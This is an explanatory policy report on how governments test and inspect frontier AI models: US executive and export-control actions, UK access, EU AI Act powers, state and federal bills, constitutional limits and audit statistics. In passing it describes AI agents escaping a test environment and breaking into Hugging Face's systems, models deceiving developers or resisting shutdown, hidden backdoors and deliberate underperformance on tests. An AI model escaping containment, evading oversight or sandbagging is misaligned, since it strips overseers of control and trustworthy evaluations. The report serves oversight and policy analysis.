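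1. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA develop a classified benchmark of how well AI models can carry out cyber operations. They consult other officials, including the head of NIST.
2. The director of the NSA, also after consultation, determines when a model's abilities make it a "covered frontier model".
3. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is working on meets that definition.
4. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The government has to protect the developer's secrets.
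5. The developer and the government choose those partners together. The aim is to let organisations that run critical infrastructure strengthen their defences before attackers can use the model.

The 30 days come before the release to partners, which may be well before the public release. Suppose a developer plans to give a model to selected banks and electricity companies on 1 October and to everyone else on 1 November. The government's access could start as early as 1 September, two months before the public release. It could also start on 30 September, because the order sets a maximum length but no minimum.

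Section 3 does not require a developer to fix a problem or delay a release, even if officials find something alarming. The benchmark covers only cyber abilities, so being unusually good at biology would not make a model a covered frontier model. Developers can't freely run a classified test themselves, although officials may share the results with them. The last clause rules out reading section 3 as authority for "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

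### Anthropic's models disappear and OpenAI's arrives slowly

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic's newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic shut off all access to both late that evening, according to *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models after U.S. government bars it* (Kahn, 2026).

The department had told Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own non-American staff. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic could not reliably check every user's nationality, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026). American customers therefore lost access too.

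A senior official blamed the export controls on Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to problems with Fable 5, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. The official said that the company had been unwilling to address the government's concerns and had lost its trust. Outsiders could not easily judge this because the government did not publish its order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* relied on Anthropic's description of it. In a statement quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026), the company agreed that officials should be able to block unsafe models through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

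Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the controls in a letter dated 30 June, 18 days after they began, and Anthropic started restoring access on 1 July. The company had first agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* reported that it had also added safeguards. The government had apparently asked Anthropic for these changes before imposing the controls, without success.

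OpenAI was preparing to launch GPT-5.6 while Anthropic's models were still unavailable, and had already shown the government its plans and the model's capabilities. On 26 June, it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners and said the government had requested this. It had told officials who the partners were. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the restricted release "bad news" because the company had planned to launch the model openly. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a wide release.

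GPT-5.6 therefore went to officials first, then to selected partners and finally to the public, much as set out in section 3. But the framework meant to govern this process did not exist yet.

The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the framework. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes it as a set of voluntary cybersecurity tests. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reports that the White House did not disclose the document, the measurements it would use or the date companies would start using it. On 10 September CBS News reported that the White House had still not released the framework.

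Officials have good reason to keep the test questions secret, because developers could otherwise train their models to do well on them, or to do badly to avoid designation. The reason for keeping the procedure secret is less clear. Developers need to know how long a review will take and who makes the decisions, and publishing this information wouldn't help anyone cheat on a test.

### Is this a licensing system?

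Critics on both the left and the right say that the United States now licenses frontier models in practice. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that the administration's steps together created such a system, though no single step did. The administration decides what standards a model must meet, who can use it early and when the public can have it. A company that has just seen a rival lose its best products will treat a government request as mandatory. On this view, the disclaimer in section 3 matters little, because the pressure on OpenAI came from export controls, which the order did not create.

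The Center for American Progress also worries about favouritism. Without public rules, officials could approve one party's national committee as a trusted partner before an election and reject the other's. They could hold back one company's model while letting a competitor release its own, perhaps a competitor in which the president's family had invested. These abuses are hypothetical, but secrecy would make them hard to detect.

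The Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning technology think tank, published a related criticism on the day of the GPT-5.6 preview. FAI's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that nobody, including the administration, knows the requirements for approval. A company can prepare for a strict licensing system if it knows the standard, but here it could spend months improving its safeguards without knowing whether it had done enough.

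The administration can reply that no rule requires every developer to get permission before releasing a model, as a licensing system would. Anthropic released Fable 5 without such permission, and officials stepped in afterwards because of specific weaknesses and, as they saw it, the company's poor response. The controls ended when Anthropic dealt with the concerns. OpenAI agreed to a request that delayed its wide launch by 12 days, a small burden if the model could help attackers break into hospitals or banks that had not yet prepared.

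Mythos Preview had shown in April how quickly hacking abilities were improving, and Congress had passed no law designed to address the problem. Waiting for one while companies released more models would also have carried risks. Even the Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

The critics argue persuasively that OpenAI had little freedom to refuse in June, because the Commerce Department had shown two weeks earlier what it could do to a developer that displeased it. Their case that this amounts to a permanent licensing system is weaker, because it depends heavily on two companies' experiences over less than a month. Better evidence would come from a developer that refused a request and released its model anyway. If officials did nothing, the system would look voluntary.

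Developers were in some ways worse off that summer than they would have been under a licensing system. They had no legal duty to wait for approval, but they also had no published conditions, no deadline for a decision and no obvious way to appeal. Companies may feel unable to refuse reviews even if the executive branch lacks the legal power to require them.

### Britain loses early access and gets it back

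The American government's influence over the country's AI developers soon affected Britain too. UK AISI had a good record of finding weaknesses, and Bloomberg described it as the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world. It was still working with CAISI, and the two published a joint assessment of a Chinese model in July. But it depended on American companies voluntarily letting it test their models.

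In September Anthropic did not give UK AISI its new Mythos 5.1 model, saying it was available only to a set of American organisations. Politico reported on 24 September that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to hold back new models from UK AISI until the US government had tested them, according to a summary in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day.

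A senior American official gave Politico two reasons: the White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models, and it expected to go first "because they're American companies". The security argument has some force, since anyone with early access to a model that finds software flaws could learn about them before the owners fix them. It is less convincing as a reason to exclude Britain, a close ally whose institute had spent two years helping these companies repair their safeguards.

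The official also said that reviewing models first had been American policy "with every new frontier model that comes out". If that was accurate, it supports the critics who doubt that testing in the United States is voluntary, because a government can review every new model first only if all the developers agree or feel that they must.

The request came after Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September. Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that UK AISI would not get access to test the companies' new models, and that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted one. UK AISI could still use publicly released models as a customer, but customers do not get versions with the safeguards removed.

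The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had changed its mind. American developers could again give UK AISI early access without getting into trouble with the White House, according to *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times. Neither the companies nor the president's representatives immediately commented. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reports that Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, had lobbied privately for the change, which covered unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

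The interruption was short, but it showed that UK AISI depends on developers' consent and, in practice, on the American government not objecting. A bigger budget or better evaluators would not remove this weakness in Britain's position. Narayan was preparing to say in a speech on 12 October that AI companies could not be left to regulate themselves. The American government had moved slightly in the same direction on 9 October, when Trump's new AI task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models.

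## What laws let a government demand inspection, and what would proposed laws add?

The British and American testing centres have to ask developers for access, but since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to make a developer open a model for testing and, if the results are bad enough, take it off the European market. China reviews chatbots before companies offer them to the public. Laws in California, New York and Illinois rely mostly on developers' own reports, though Illinois also requires a yearly audit. The US federal government and Britain have no law written for inspecting frontier models.

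### The European Union

The EU's AI Act gives the Commission a series of powers over general-purpose models, which the EU AI Office uses on its behalf. Suppose the office suspects that a model already on sale in Europe can help people attack power grids. It could proceed as follows:

1. Under Article 91, it can require the developer to hand over the technical documents that the Act obliges it to keep, along with any other information needed to check whether it is obeying the law. The request has to give a purpose and a deadline.
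2. Under Article 92, it can evaluate the model itself if the documents are not enough, or if it is investigating a risk serious enough to affect the whole EU. It can demand access through a programming interface or by other technical means, including access to source code. It can also appoint independent experts to do the testing.
3. Under Article 93, it can require the developer to reduce a serious risk that the evaluation has revealed. It can also restrict sales of the model, or order the developer to withdraw it.
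4. Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a developer that refuses access, gives misleading answers or ignores an order. The maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore pay a fine of up to €600 million for keeping inspectors out. The office can hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer before it demands information or access, so much of a dispute may take place before anyone outside hears of it.

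Article 92 does not mention weights, which store what a model has learned. An inspector who has only the source code, the program that trains or runs the model, cannot examine them. The article's reference to other technical means is probably broad enough to cover white-box access, but a developer could contest that in court.

If a scientific panel of independent experts suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, it can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" with its reasons. The Commission may then use its powers, but it doesn't have to.

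The Act places its heaviest duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", and presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations has it. These developers must test their models for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Many follow the EU's voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) points out that the code commits signatories to having qualified outsiders evaluate their models.

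Developers that release a model under an open-source licence and publish its weights and design information do not have to prepare some of the documents. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. The exemption does not apply if the model has systemic risk, so a developer cannot avoid the safety duties for a very powerful model by releasing it as open source.

The Act leaves a large gap before release because it excludes research, testing and development done before a developer places a model on the EU market. The Commission therefore has no clear right to test a model that a company is still finishing, though UK AISI has often tested such models with the developer's consent. A company could also use a powerful model internally for months before the Act applied to it.

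The duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's powers to enforce them began a year later. Developers whose models were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed a separate part of the Act, the rules for high-risk AI systems such as those used in hiring. By early December 2026 the Commission had held its enforcement powers for only four months, too short a time to tell how willing it is to use them against a developer that resists.

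### China

China's main rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023. A company that offers a public service capable of influencing opinion must carry out a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. Officials can also inspect a service, and the company must explain where its training data came from and how its algorithm works.

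The accompanying 2024 technical standard requires companies to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that officials were also testing companies' models themselves with batches of questions. Because this testing happens before public launch, China has more control than the EU over when a model is released.

The inspectors look for different risks, however. The standard's first category is content that violates "core socialist values", and many of the others concern discrimination, privacy and commercial wrongdoing. A chatbot could refuse every forbidden political question and still be able to explain how to disable a substation. The rules also exempt models that a company develops but doesn't offer to the public in mainland China, so they don't cover internal use. The EU's rules don't cover it either.

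### Three American states

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and to follow it. They must also send the state's emergency services office regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally, which the EU's law largely doesn't cover. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger, and the state can seek fines of up to $1 million per violation.

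New York's RAISE Act, which applies from January 2027, is similar but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. It also creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Illinois went further with SB 315. Charnock, Williams and colleagues quote its requirement that large developers "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit" of their compliance. But the developer hires the auditor, and the auditor mostly checks whether the developer kept the promises in its own framework, so a company that promised little could pass easily.

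The limits of self-reporting became obvious in the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, when the agents escaped from a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had no duty to report this under SB 53, according to Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute*, because the law defines a critical safety incident so narrowly. It recognises four kinds:

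- someone gains access to a model's weights or steals them, and this leads to death or bodily injury
- a catastrophic risk comes true, which means more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around its controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, and outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour

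The agents were out of control, but they had injured nobody and the damage was far below $1 billion. The fourth kind comes closest to covering the episode, but the state would have had to show deception and a higher risk of catastrophe, and the episode had begun in a test. The law was meant to give officials early warning, yet it did not cover an attack by AI agents on another company because the attack had caused too little harm.

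Some members of Congress want a lower threshold. One bill, described by Capitol Releases, would require developers of the most capable models to tell the Commerce Department within seven days about dangerous activity, including a model's attempts to evade human oversight or resist shutdown.

### The US federal government and Britain

American officials have no general power to make a developer submit a model for testing. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* says Executive Order 14409 could not have created that power by itself. The order cites no statute for its testing scheme, and the article argues that courts would quickly block a compulsory permit system that no statute authorised.

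The executive branch can adapt older laws. President Biden's 2023 order used the Korean War-era Defense Production Act to make developers of the largest models report their safety test results. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. The export controls on Anthropic in June 2026 show that such laws can be powerful, but Congress wrote export law to control what leaves the country and included no procedure for examining a model.

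Britain's legal powers are weaker still. The government said in July 2024 that it would legislate for the most powerful models, but UK AISI was still relying on developers' consent in autumn 2026. Some British regulators have compulsory powers for other purposes. The Information Commissioner, for example, can demand documents and inspect premises to check how a company handles personal data, but these powers would be of little use for finding out whether a model could write malware.

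### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed proposal in Congress is H.R. 9925, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It would put developers into three tiers, and those in a higher tier would also have all the duties of the tiers below. The amounts of money cover the previous three years.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
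| Large | Also has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework; register with the government; hire an auditor every year |
| Very large | Also has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion on AI development | Hire a licensed verifier to assess it continuously |

The yearly audit resembles the one in Illinois. The auditor would check whether the company had followed its own framework, though here the government would set minimum requirements for what a framework contains. The company would have to open its records, systems and staff to the auditor, but could insist that the auditor work on its premises and take no notes. Neither the company nor the auditor could have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee could not depend on the result.

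The licensed verifier would have the harder job of judging whether the company's precautions are good enough. It would see unredacted records and report at least every six months. The report would go to the Commerce Department and the company at the same time, so the company could not tone it down first. The company would then have 14 days to say what it would fix, and the verifier another seven to say whether that was adequate. A verifier could lose its licence if a model it had approved turned out to be unsafe, unless it had spotted the problem and the company had ignored its advice.

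The verifier would apply a loose standard, accepting precautions if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A developer that believes its model will cure diseases and double economic growth could use that test to justify a considerable chance of disaster. The bill gives no method for weighing benefits against risk, so the verifier would have to find one, or the Commerce Department would have to set one by regulation.

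The bill gives almost all access to private auditors and verifiers. Officials could read the verifiers' full reports and supporting material, and could order an extra assessment after an incident. But the bill gives them no express right to test a model themselves, so a government that wanted to try a model on its own simulated power station would still have to ask for access.

The bill defines a critical safety incident much more broadly than California does. It includes loss of control and theft of model weights, even if nobody is hurt. Under the bill, OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face breach within 72 hours.

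Breaking most of these rules would cost a developer up to $1 million per violation for each day it continued. At the maximum rate, the company with a turnover of 20 billion would reach the EU's maximum fine after 600 days of a single violation, leaving aside the exchange rate. It would reach that amount sooner if it committed several violations at once.

The commerce secretary could also suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". A first order would last up to 45 days, and a renewable final order 90 days. Ignoring an order could cost $10 million a day, and a person who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years. A developer could get a hearing at the Commerce Department within weeks, but it could not go to court until the secretary had made the order final, except on constitutional grounds. An order as short as the 18-day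 controls on Anthropic in June might end before any judge had considered whether it was justified.

In return, this would become the federal government's only way to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophe. Officials could no longer use export controls for that purpose, although they might still do so and give a different reason, such as keeping technology away from foreigners.

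#### How soon would it work?

Audits on this scale need auditors and methods that hardly exist yet. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) raised this objection to OpenAI's proposed federal framework, whose evaluations and third-party audits depended on methods nobody had developed. The FRONTIER Act partly allows for the problem by starting the verification duty only after the government has licensed a verifier that can take on a client, so the duty would never begin if no organisation qualified. If Congress passed the bill on 1 January 2027, the licensing rules would be due by the end of June. Even if the first verifier received its licence the same day, the largest developers would have until the end of June 2028 to hire one.

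A new under secretary of commerce for AI security would handle the licensing. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that the bill creates this official in a single line of its definitions. The official would also write the rules for safety frameworks and receive the incident reports, so a slow appointment would delay nearly everything else.

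The bill would override state laws much sooner. It bars states from imposing new obligations on developers for safety transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples of the laws the bill targets. The ban has no delayed start, but large developers would have a year to publish their federal frameworks and arrange their first audits. If courts read "new" to include existing laws, as the summary implies, some state duties could lapse months before the federal ones replaced them.

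Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticises the bill for overriding state safeguards and for giving whistleblowers no way to report violations. The argument for overriding state laws is that developers would otherwise face different deadlines and audits in each state, and that the federal bill requires more than any state does today. That argument is much stronger once the federal system is running, so delaying the override until then would remove most of the difficulty.

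An earlier draft law, the Great American AI Act, raised the same dispute in June. Its wording could have overridden the same three state laws, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), and it would also have established CAISI permanently in law.

Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsored the FRONTIER Act, which the House referred to two committees on 23 July (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). One sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted a committee to take it up in September and add rules on containing models after the Hugging Face breach (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Committees passed 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). The FRONTIER Act had not become law by early December.

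#### A bill that would send the weights to the NSA

S. 5061, a bill from Democratic Senator Mark Warner, would require developers to let the NSA inspect a frontier model at least 21 days before they put it on the market, according to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*. Developers would have to hand over the weights and details of how the model runs. Those that failed to do so would be fined at least $100,000 for each day the model remained available, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026*.

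This would give officials white-box access, which neither the FRONTIER Act nor Executive Order 14409 guarantees. It would also give copies of the most valuable models to an intelligence agency, which could learn to use them for its own operations. The bill covers any model that shows, or could be modified to show, high performance at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public safety (U.S. Senate, 2026). This definition avoids a fixed threshold for training calculations, which better training methods could make obsolete, but a developer might not know whether its model qualified until it had tested it.

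### What the US Constitution allows

Any American inspection law also has to satisfy the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches and protects businesses as well as homes. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the owner of an electrical and plumbing firm in Idaho refused to let a safety inspector into the back of the business without a warrant, although a federal law allowed inspections without one. The Supreme Court sided with the owner but made the warrant fairly easy to get. The government does not have to suspect the firm of wrongdoing. It can instead show a judge that it chose the firm under a neutral plan, such as one that covers every business of a certain type in turn.

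The Court allows inspections without a warrant in "closely regulated" industries. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), police inspecting a Brooklyn junkyard under a state law had found stolen vehicle parts. The Court upheld the search and set three conditions for such inspections. The government must have a substantial interest in regulating the business, and inspections without a warrant must be necessary for that regulation to work. The law must also substitute for a warrant by telling owners what to expect and limiting when, where and how inspectors can search.

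AI developers probably do not belong in this category. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Court said it had recognised only four such industries: selling alcohol, dealing in guns, mining and running a junkyard. It refused to add hotels, though cities had regulated them for centuries. Frontier AI has a much shorter history of regulation, even if its dangers are greater.

*Patel* also shows how Congress could write a law that courts would uphold. Los Angeles had required hotels to show their guest registers to the police on demand, and an owner who refused could be arrested on the spot. The Court struck this down because owners had no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review the demand before they faced a penalty. An AI law could meet this objection by having officials send a written demand to inspect a model, which the company could challenge before a judge, on a timetable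 quick enough to get a ruling before the model launches. Officials could still act at once in an emergency.

Using private auditors might not avoid the Fourth Amendment issue. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court applied the amendment to drug tests that private railways carried out under federal rules. A developer could similarly argue that a verifier it must admit by law is searching on the government's behalf. The FRONTIER Act gives developers some protection because the government must go to court to collect a penalty. But few companies may want to test the Fourth Amendment argument if the fine can reach $1 million a day while the dispute continues.

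#### Trade secrets

A separate protection covers trade secrets after a company hands them to the government. Monsanto, a pesticide maker, gave the Environmental Protection Agency health and safety data, and sued over a law that let the agency disclose some of it and use it to evaluate competitors' products. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property, and that the government may have to pay when it destroys their value.

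Whether the government had to pay depended on what it had promised. Between 1972 and 1978, the law guaranteed confidentiality for data that companies marked as trade secrets, so Monsanto could claim compensation if the agency broke that promise. From 1978, the law set out how the agency could use the data, so a company that submitted data after that in exchange for permission to sell a pesticide knew the terms and had no such claim.

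Congress could therefore require developers to submit secrets if it stated the terms in advance, but it could not assume that permission to sell a product justifies any terms at all. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that would have let the state publish the ingredients of each brand of cigarette. Publishing a model's weights would harm its owner far more, so a law that kept submitted weights confidential would be more likely to survive a legal challenge. The FRONTIER Act exempts verifiers' reports from freedom-of-information requests, and federal employees who leak trade secrets already commit a crime. Neither rule would help much if a foreign spy stole the weights from a government server, and compensation could not make them secret again.

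### Resident inspectors and bank examiners

Charnock, Williams and colleagues cite nuclear power and banking as industries where outsiders already inspect companies from within. In both, the inspectors work for the government and have a legal right to be there.

The Atomic Energy Act lets the Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspect the plants it licenses. The commission's rule on inspections, 10 CFR 50.70, requires the owner of a power reactor to provide rent-free office space for inspectors. Resident inspectors, who work at the plant full-time, get the same immediate access as regular employees once they have identified themselves and followed the safety rules. Staff may not warn colleagues that an inspector is coming unless the inspector asks them to. The commission began placing inspectors at plants in the late 1970s and expanded the programme after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island.

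The equivalent law for national banks, 12 U.S.C. 481, lets federal examiners make "a thorough examination of all the affairs of the bank" and question its officers under oath. Most banks have a full examination every 12 or 18 months, and examiners work at the largest ones all year. Under another provision, a bank can show its regulator a privileged document without losing the privilege. A similar rule for AI could ease one of the strongest objections to inspection, that whatever a company shows an inspector may end up in a lawsuit, though it would protect only documents that were already privileged.

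Neither law would transfer easily to AI, because reactors and national banks need permission to operate. The government can make inspection a condition of the licence or charter and threaten to revoke that permission, which matters more to the owner than a fine. An American developer needs no licence to train a model. The FRONTIER Act would move slightly closer to licensing, since a large developer could not develop or operate a frontier model without filing a disclosure statement and paying a fee. But the statement mostly covers ownership and contact details, and officials could not reject it over the company's safety record.

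Nuclear inspectors also know fairly well what a safe reactor looks like, and bank examiners have agreed rules for measuring capital. An AI inspector with the same right of entry would have far less settled knowledge to apply. This is a reason to expect less from the first inspections but a weaker reason to delay them, because the nuclear commission learned a good deal about running its own programme from having people at the plants.

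### Inspecting across borders

A government can force a company to cooperate only if the company has something within its reach, such as an office, a data centre or customers. The EU relies mainly on customers, which gives it influence over American and Chinese developers who want to sell there. But developers can choose to stay out of the market, as Meta did in 2024 when it withheld from the EU a model that could process images, blaming unpredictable regulation. Britain has a smaller market, so it would face a greater risk of this if it made inspection compulsory. A market also gives a government no power over a model that a foreign company never sells, even if an attack using that model could reach the country.

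*Governance of superintelligence*, a 2023 essay by Sam Altman and two colleagues at OpenAI, proposed an international inspectorate and compared it to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The new agency would inspect the most powerful AI systems, require audits and restrict how developers used the systems. A weakness of the comparison is that a copy of a model's weights fits on a few hard drives, whereas IAEA inspectors can count and weigh uranium, and making it usable in a bomb takes large, specialised plants.

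*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues, 2023) proposes leaving the inspection of companies to their own governments. An international body would certify countries instead of developers, by checking whether each country had adequate rules and enforced them. Members would refuse to import AI products from countries without a certificate, and could refuse to export chips to them. International aviation works in a broadly similar way. Neither China nor the United States would have to admit foreign inspectors to its laboratories, but the scheme depends on both accepting a third party's verdict on their own regulators. The United Nations set up a scientific panel on AI in 2025 to summarise research, but gave it no inspection powers.

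The Chemical Weapons Convention has the most intrusive inspections that most countries have ever accepted. Since 1997, a member that suspects another of cheating has been able to demand a "challenge inspection" of almost any site at short notice, though no country requested one in the convention's first 25 years. The host can cover equipment or switch off computers during an inspection to protect unrelated secrets. In the United States, the Fourth Amendment still applies, so under the law that implements the treaty, officials must get a warrant from a judge if the owner of a chemical plant turns the international inspectors away.

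## How much access does an inspector need?

The AI Act gives inspectors the right to examine a model but doesn't mention weights, which leaves open what they get to see. How much access they need depends on what they want to find out. An inspector who sees only a model's outputs can prove that it has a dangerous capability, but can rarely rule one out. Finding out whether a model or its developer is hiding something usually takes deeper access.

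### What a clean test proves

Suppose an inspector sends a model 3,000 harmful requests and it refuses all of them. The model may never fail, or its failures may be too rare for 3,000 requests to reveal. If it fails on a share p of such requests, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. By the usual 95% standard, the inspector can rule out any value of p that would make a clean result less than 5% likely. These steps give the highest value that remains:

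1. Set (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05.
2. Take logarithms of both sides, so that n × ln(1 − p) equals ln 0.05, which is about −3.
3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/n.

After 3,000 requests without a failure, an inspector can rule out only failure rates above 3/n, or one in 1,000. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) gives the expected number of failures as the failure rate multiplied by the number of requests. A model that passed this test could still fail a million times in a billion similar requests. To lower that limit to 1,000 failures, the inspector would need three million requests without a failure.

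Small tests leave far more room for error. UK AISI gave Mythos Preview ten attempts at taking over its simulated office network. If a model failed all ten, its true success rate could still be as high as 26%. (The 3/n shortcut is accurate only above about 30 trials, so this figure comes from the full formula.)

A clean test result, meaning one with no failures, is stronger evidence against common failures than against rare ones. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), a paper from a security company's research lab, compares the possibility that a model fails at a given rate with the possibility that it fails half as often. With 520 prompts, the size of a public test set called AdvBench, a clean result favours the safer possibility by about 14 to 1 if the two rates are 1 in 100 and 1 in 200, but by only 1.3 to 1 if they are 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000. If the higher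 rate is below about 1 in 72,000, even 100,000 prompts without a failure would not double the odds that the model is the safer one. Sending more prompts therefore works well for checking for frequent problems, such as biased answers, but poorly for rare catastrophic ones.

If an inspector gets working instructions for a nerve agent out of a model and can do it again, that settles whether the model can produce them, which no clean result can do. The skill of the attacks also matters more than their number. Kaur imagines an attack that would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If that attack fails once, the result is as informative as about 4,400 clean prompts at the 1-in-1,000 rate. But an attack that breaks nearly every model, safe or unsafe, reveals little about whether the model being inspected is safe.

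The 3/n bound also assumes that the inspector draws prompts at random from the requests the model will receive, but attackers choose their requests and keep the ones that work. If the inspector typed all 3,000 requests in plain English, the model could still fail on one in ten requests that are translated into Zulu or spread over ten innocent-looking messages.

The attempts also have to be independent. Thirty attempts at each of 100 tasks make 3,000 runs, but they sample only 100 tasks. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined developers' reports of failure rates at or near zero. One OpenAI result came from repeated attempts at a single task, while Anthropic counted tasks and allowed 30 attempts at each. If a developer reports "0%" without giving the number of trials, nobody can calculate a bound on the failure rate.

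### The argument that black-box access is insufficient

In early 2024, *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues) argued that inspectors could not solve these problems by writing better prompts. As far as the public knew, outside audits of the leading models had relied mainly on examining inputs and outputs. Some companies wanted this to continue. Google told EU lawmakers in 2021 that there would always be better ways to check an AI system than direct access to its source code, a claim that Casper and colleagues call unsubstantiated.

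Their basic objection is that inspectors can try only a tiny share of a model's possible inputs, so they have to guess which ones matter. Inspectors can easily miss a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger. They also can't test a filter separately from the model behind it. And a developer that knows the test questions can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying problem.

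White-box access allows three methods that do not depend so heavily on guessing:

- An attack program can calculate how changing each part of a prompt would affect the chance of a harmful answer, and use this to search for a prompt that works.
- Researchers can study the model's internal activity for signs of knowledge that its answers do not reveal.
- They can retrain the model on a few examples to see whether an ability it seems to lack was only dormant.

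Casper and colleagues also want "outside-the-box" access, meaning documents, training data and the developer's own test results. An inspector who knows what the company has already tested can test for other things.

The paper shows convincingly that deeper access makes more kinds of test possible, but it doesn't measure how much better an inspection becomes. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, took a more cautious position. They considered black-box access the minimum for a useful audit, and pointed out that output tests work on any design of model, show how the system actually behaves, and avoid some of the risks of deeper access. They left open when an auditor needs more.

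### Measuring what access is worth

Cen later helped to measure this, in the study by Goyal and colleagues from November 2026. The researchers replaced the human auditor with a probe, a small neural network that they trained on examples with known answers. They varied three resources:

- **Access:** The probe saw only the model's final output, or also the scores or probabilities behind it, or also its hidden layers, the stages of calculation between input and output.
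- **Data:** The probe had fewer or more queries to learn from.
- **Computing power:** The probe itself was smaller or larger.

They ran every combination 64 times, varying the random choices involved, on three different tasks.

In the fairness task, the probe had to estimate how differently a model treated two groups on average. The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers, which sort inputs into two categories, and gave the probe between 4 and 100 queries for each estimate. A larger probe reduced the average error, measured on a scale from 0 to 1, by 0.02 to 0.10. More queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10, provided the probe was fairly large. Deeper access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because this kind of unfairness is a difference between average outputs, which an auditor can estimate from the outputs alone.

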